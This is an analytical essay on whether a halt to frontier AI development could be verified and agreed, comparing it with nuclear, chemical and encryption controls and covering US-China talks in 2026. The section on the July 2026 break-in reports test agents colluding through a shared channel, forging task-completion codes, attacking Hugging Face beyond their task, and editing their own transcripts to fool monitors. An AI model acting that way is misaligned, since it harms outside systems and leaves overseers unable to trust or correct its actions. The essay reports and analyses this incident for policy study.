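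Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify mainly because they would apply to software, which the owner could change after inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight and range. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But a ban on small armed drones would also cover those with human pilots, which armies value highly, so states would have to give up more to get a limit that is easier to check.

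### What a halt would require

Halting AI development would require much larger sacrifices than the past successes did. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue when it accepted limits on them, whereas new models are the main business of several AI companies. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want better models too. Existing models would remain in use, so a halt would sacrifice only future improvements, but investors have already paid for those. The nearest thing to a substitute is slower progress, which Amodei proposes.

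At first, relatively few parties would need to agree to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. One country can restrain itself for much longer if it has no rival nearby, as Japan once did, but no country developing AI is as isolated as Japan was. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Japan's rulers took control of gunsmiths in the early 1600s and ordered very few guns for about 250 years. When American warships arrived in 1853, their cannon fired 64-pound shot, while the guns defending Japan's coast fired shot of six to eight pounds.

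The best reason to think a halt could be verified is that the largest models need many thousands of chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about four times the proposed limit.

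A limit as low as 10²⁴ operations would be difficult to enforce. If a modern chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100 chips would reach the limit in about 58 days. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 100 chips fit in one room. Better algorithms would make enforcement even harder. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to stay equally strict, and about 13 chips could then reach it in 58 days.

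Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. They would track chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies to find those already sold. A higher limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but nobody knows how much it takes to produce a dangerous model.

The United States has so far used its control over chips mainly to compete with China. By May 2026 it had eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, but kept strict limits on the most advanced ones, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. It tightened its restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Scharre and Lamberth warned that export controls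 can push a country to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, tracking the world's chips without Chinese help will be harder.

Retaliation would deter cheating only if it came soon enough. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a secret project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead. If a rival discovers it after four months and needs another six to restart its own training, the cheater gains little. But if AI speeds up research so that the secret project needs only eight months, the rival restarts too late. Faster progress would therefore make a halt less stable. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that relies on a faster threat, each power's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects.

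There are few earlier rules to build on. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but it allows companies to train such models if they meet those duties.

### Whether older technologies are good models

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for a halt, and researchers disagree about how much of their governance would transfer to AI. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verification for AI could be no harder than what inspectors have already done with nuclear weapons, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also compare chips with uranium, but note that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. They add that a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone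 with suitable computers can run it.

Politics may be as great an obstacle as technology. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, say Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. China might also see an AI halt as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and object to it. However, Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead under their treaty, so Americans may object as well.

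According to Hatz, the nuclear analogy shows which policies would fail for AI, provides theories of deterrence, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But the success rate of nuclear treaties would be a good estimate for AI only if the two technologies were alike in the ways that affect success.

People sometimes exaggerate the differences between AI and nuclear technology. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disputes the common argument that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most nuclear proliferation crises were partly disputes about where that line was. States drew it through long negotiations and adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. It took more than a decade after the Second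 World War to create the agency.

Vermeer compared four technologies, including encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The table below gives his ratings and adds a column for AI that is not his.

| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
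| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes for the best models, lower for older ones |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not published weights |

Vermeer's rating of genetic engineering as "not dual-use" is questionable. He rated it that way because he set aside its use in weapons, but Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to design new germs.

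Training a large AI model resembles developing nuclear technology, since it takes scarce equipment that governments can find. Once someone publishes the model's weights, it resembles encryption. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge and software spread anyway, and constitutional protection for free speech made the controls legally doubtful. Vermeer warns against relying on control of software or weights. These comparisons favour limits on training over limits on the use of models that are already public.

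Even agreements about physical materials need more than inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) presents five case studies covering nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, and all five include a violation or an accusation of bad faith. For instance, Iranian opponents of the government exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken the rules. Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification will probably be essential for AI. Their cases also suggest that governments should protect whistleblowers, since outsiders and defectors exposed the secret programmes in both Iran and the Soviet Union.

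### The July 2026 break-in

Whether limits on AI would still come before the harm depends on which harm they are meant to prevent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation group METR, investigate. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

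OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a system for installing software. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of one another in that system and began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

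Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that would show their tasks were complete. They wrongly believed the scoring system would also read the record of how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

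This was a real intrusion into another company's systems, so rules to stop AI agents from escaping their developers' control would now come after the first harm, though they could still come before large-scale harm. The definition of "early" affects which historical cases are comparable, but not how useful the rules would be.

The Hugging Face break-in could also serve as a warning shot. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, but that an incident that made the public sharply aware of catastrophic danger might change this. The break-in did not have that effect on President Trump. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he would leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is". The Option Space lists a clear cause as one of its conditions for a treaty. The cause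 of the break-in was fairly clear, but no trusted international body was ready to draft a treaty.

### Is AI unlike every past case?

Earlier agreements restrained a particular weapon, chemical or experiment, and countries kept the rest of their science and industry. Frontier AI is a way of producing new science and industry, so stopping its development means giving up benefits that nobody can list in advance. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to late nineteenth-century countries agreeing to "no industrialization". It is hard to think of a treaty that has required anything comparable.

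AI may also resist being monitored. A missile cannot alter the records inspectors use to check it, but the agents in July tried to alter theirs. They researched how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions and found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked had been successfully altered, always in small ways. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable.

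Governments do not have to restrain AI as a whole. Countries restricted poison gas, explosive bullets and submarines, with mixed results, without giving up chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Scharre and Lamberth stress that the failures came from how submarines and aeroplanes worked in war, not from any difficulty in defining them. Governments can also check compliance with a limit on AI training by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without relying on what an AI system reports about itself.

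This reply is persuasive for narrow limits, which resemble past agreements fairly closely. It is less persuasive for a halt, because the largest training runs are the main way of making AI more capable in general. Past successes are therefore weak evidence that a halt would hold, but past failures are also weak evidence that it wouldn't, because none of those failures involved a technology that many experts thought might kill everyone, including its owners.

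### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a halt, have begun to talk, but neither has accepted a limit on AI training. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first understanding on AI and nuclear weapons, and it included no means of verification.

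Xi visited Washington for three days in September 2026. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that he called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted new restrictions. Officials had already been discussing safeguards in private, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also adopted the term "super intelligence" for the technology. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Mills reports that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI.

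The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails", without defining superintelligence. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

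Bessent's words leave it unclear which military decisions require a human. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target after losing its radio signal would break the broader rule but might be allowed under the narrower one. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

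An unwritten agreement can hold. Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status has made little difference to whether countries keep their promises, and the superpowers showed restraint on neutron bombs without a treaty. But those governments knew which weapon they were restricting, while the United States and China have yet to say which uses of AI their agreement rules out.

The incident channel is more concrete. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, though the hotline did not limit any weapons.
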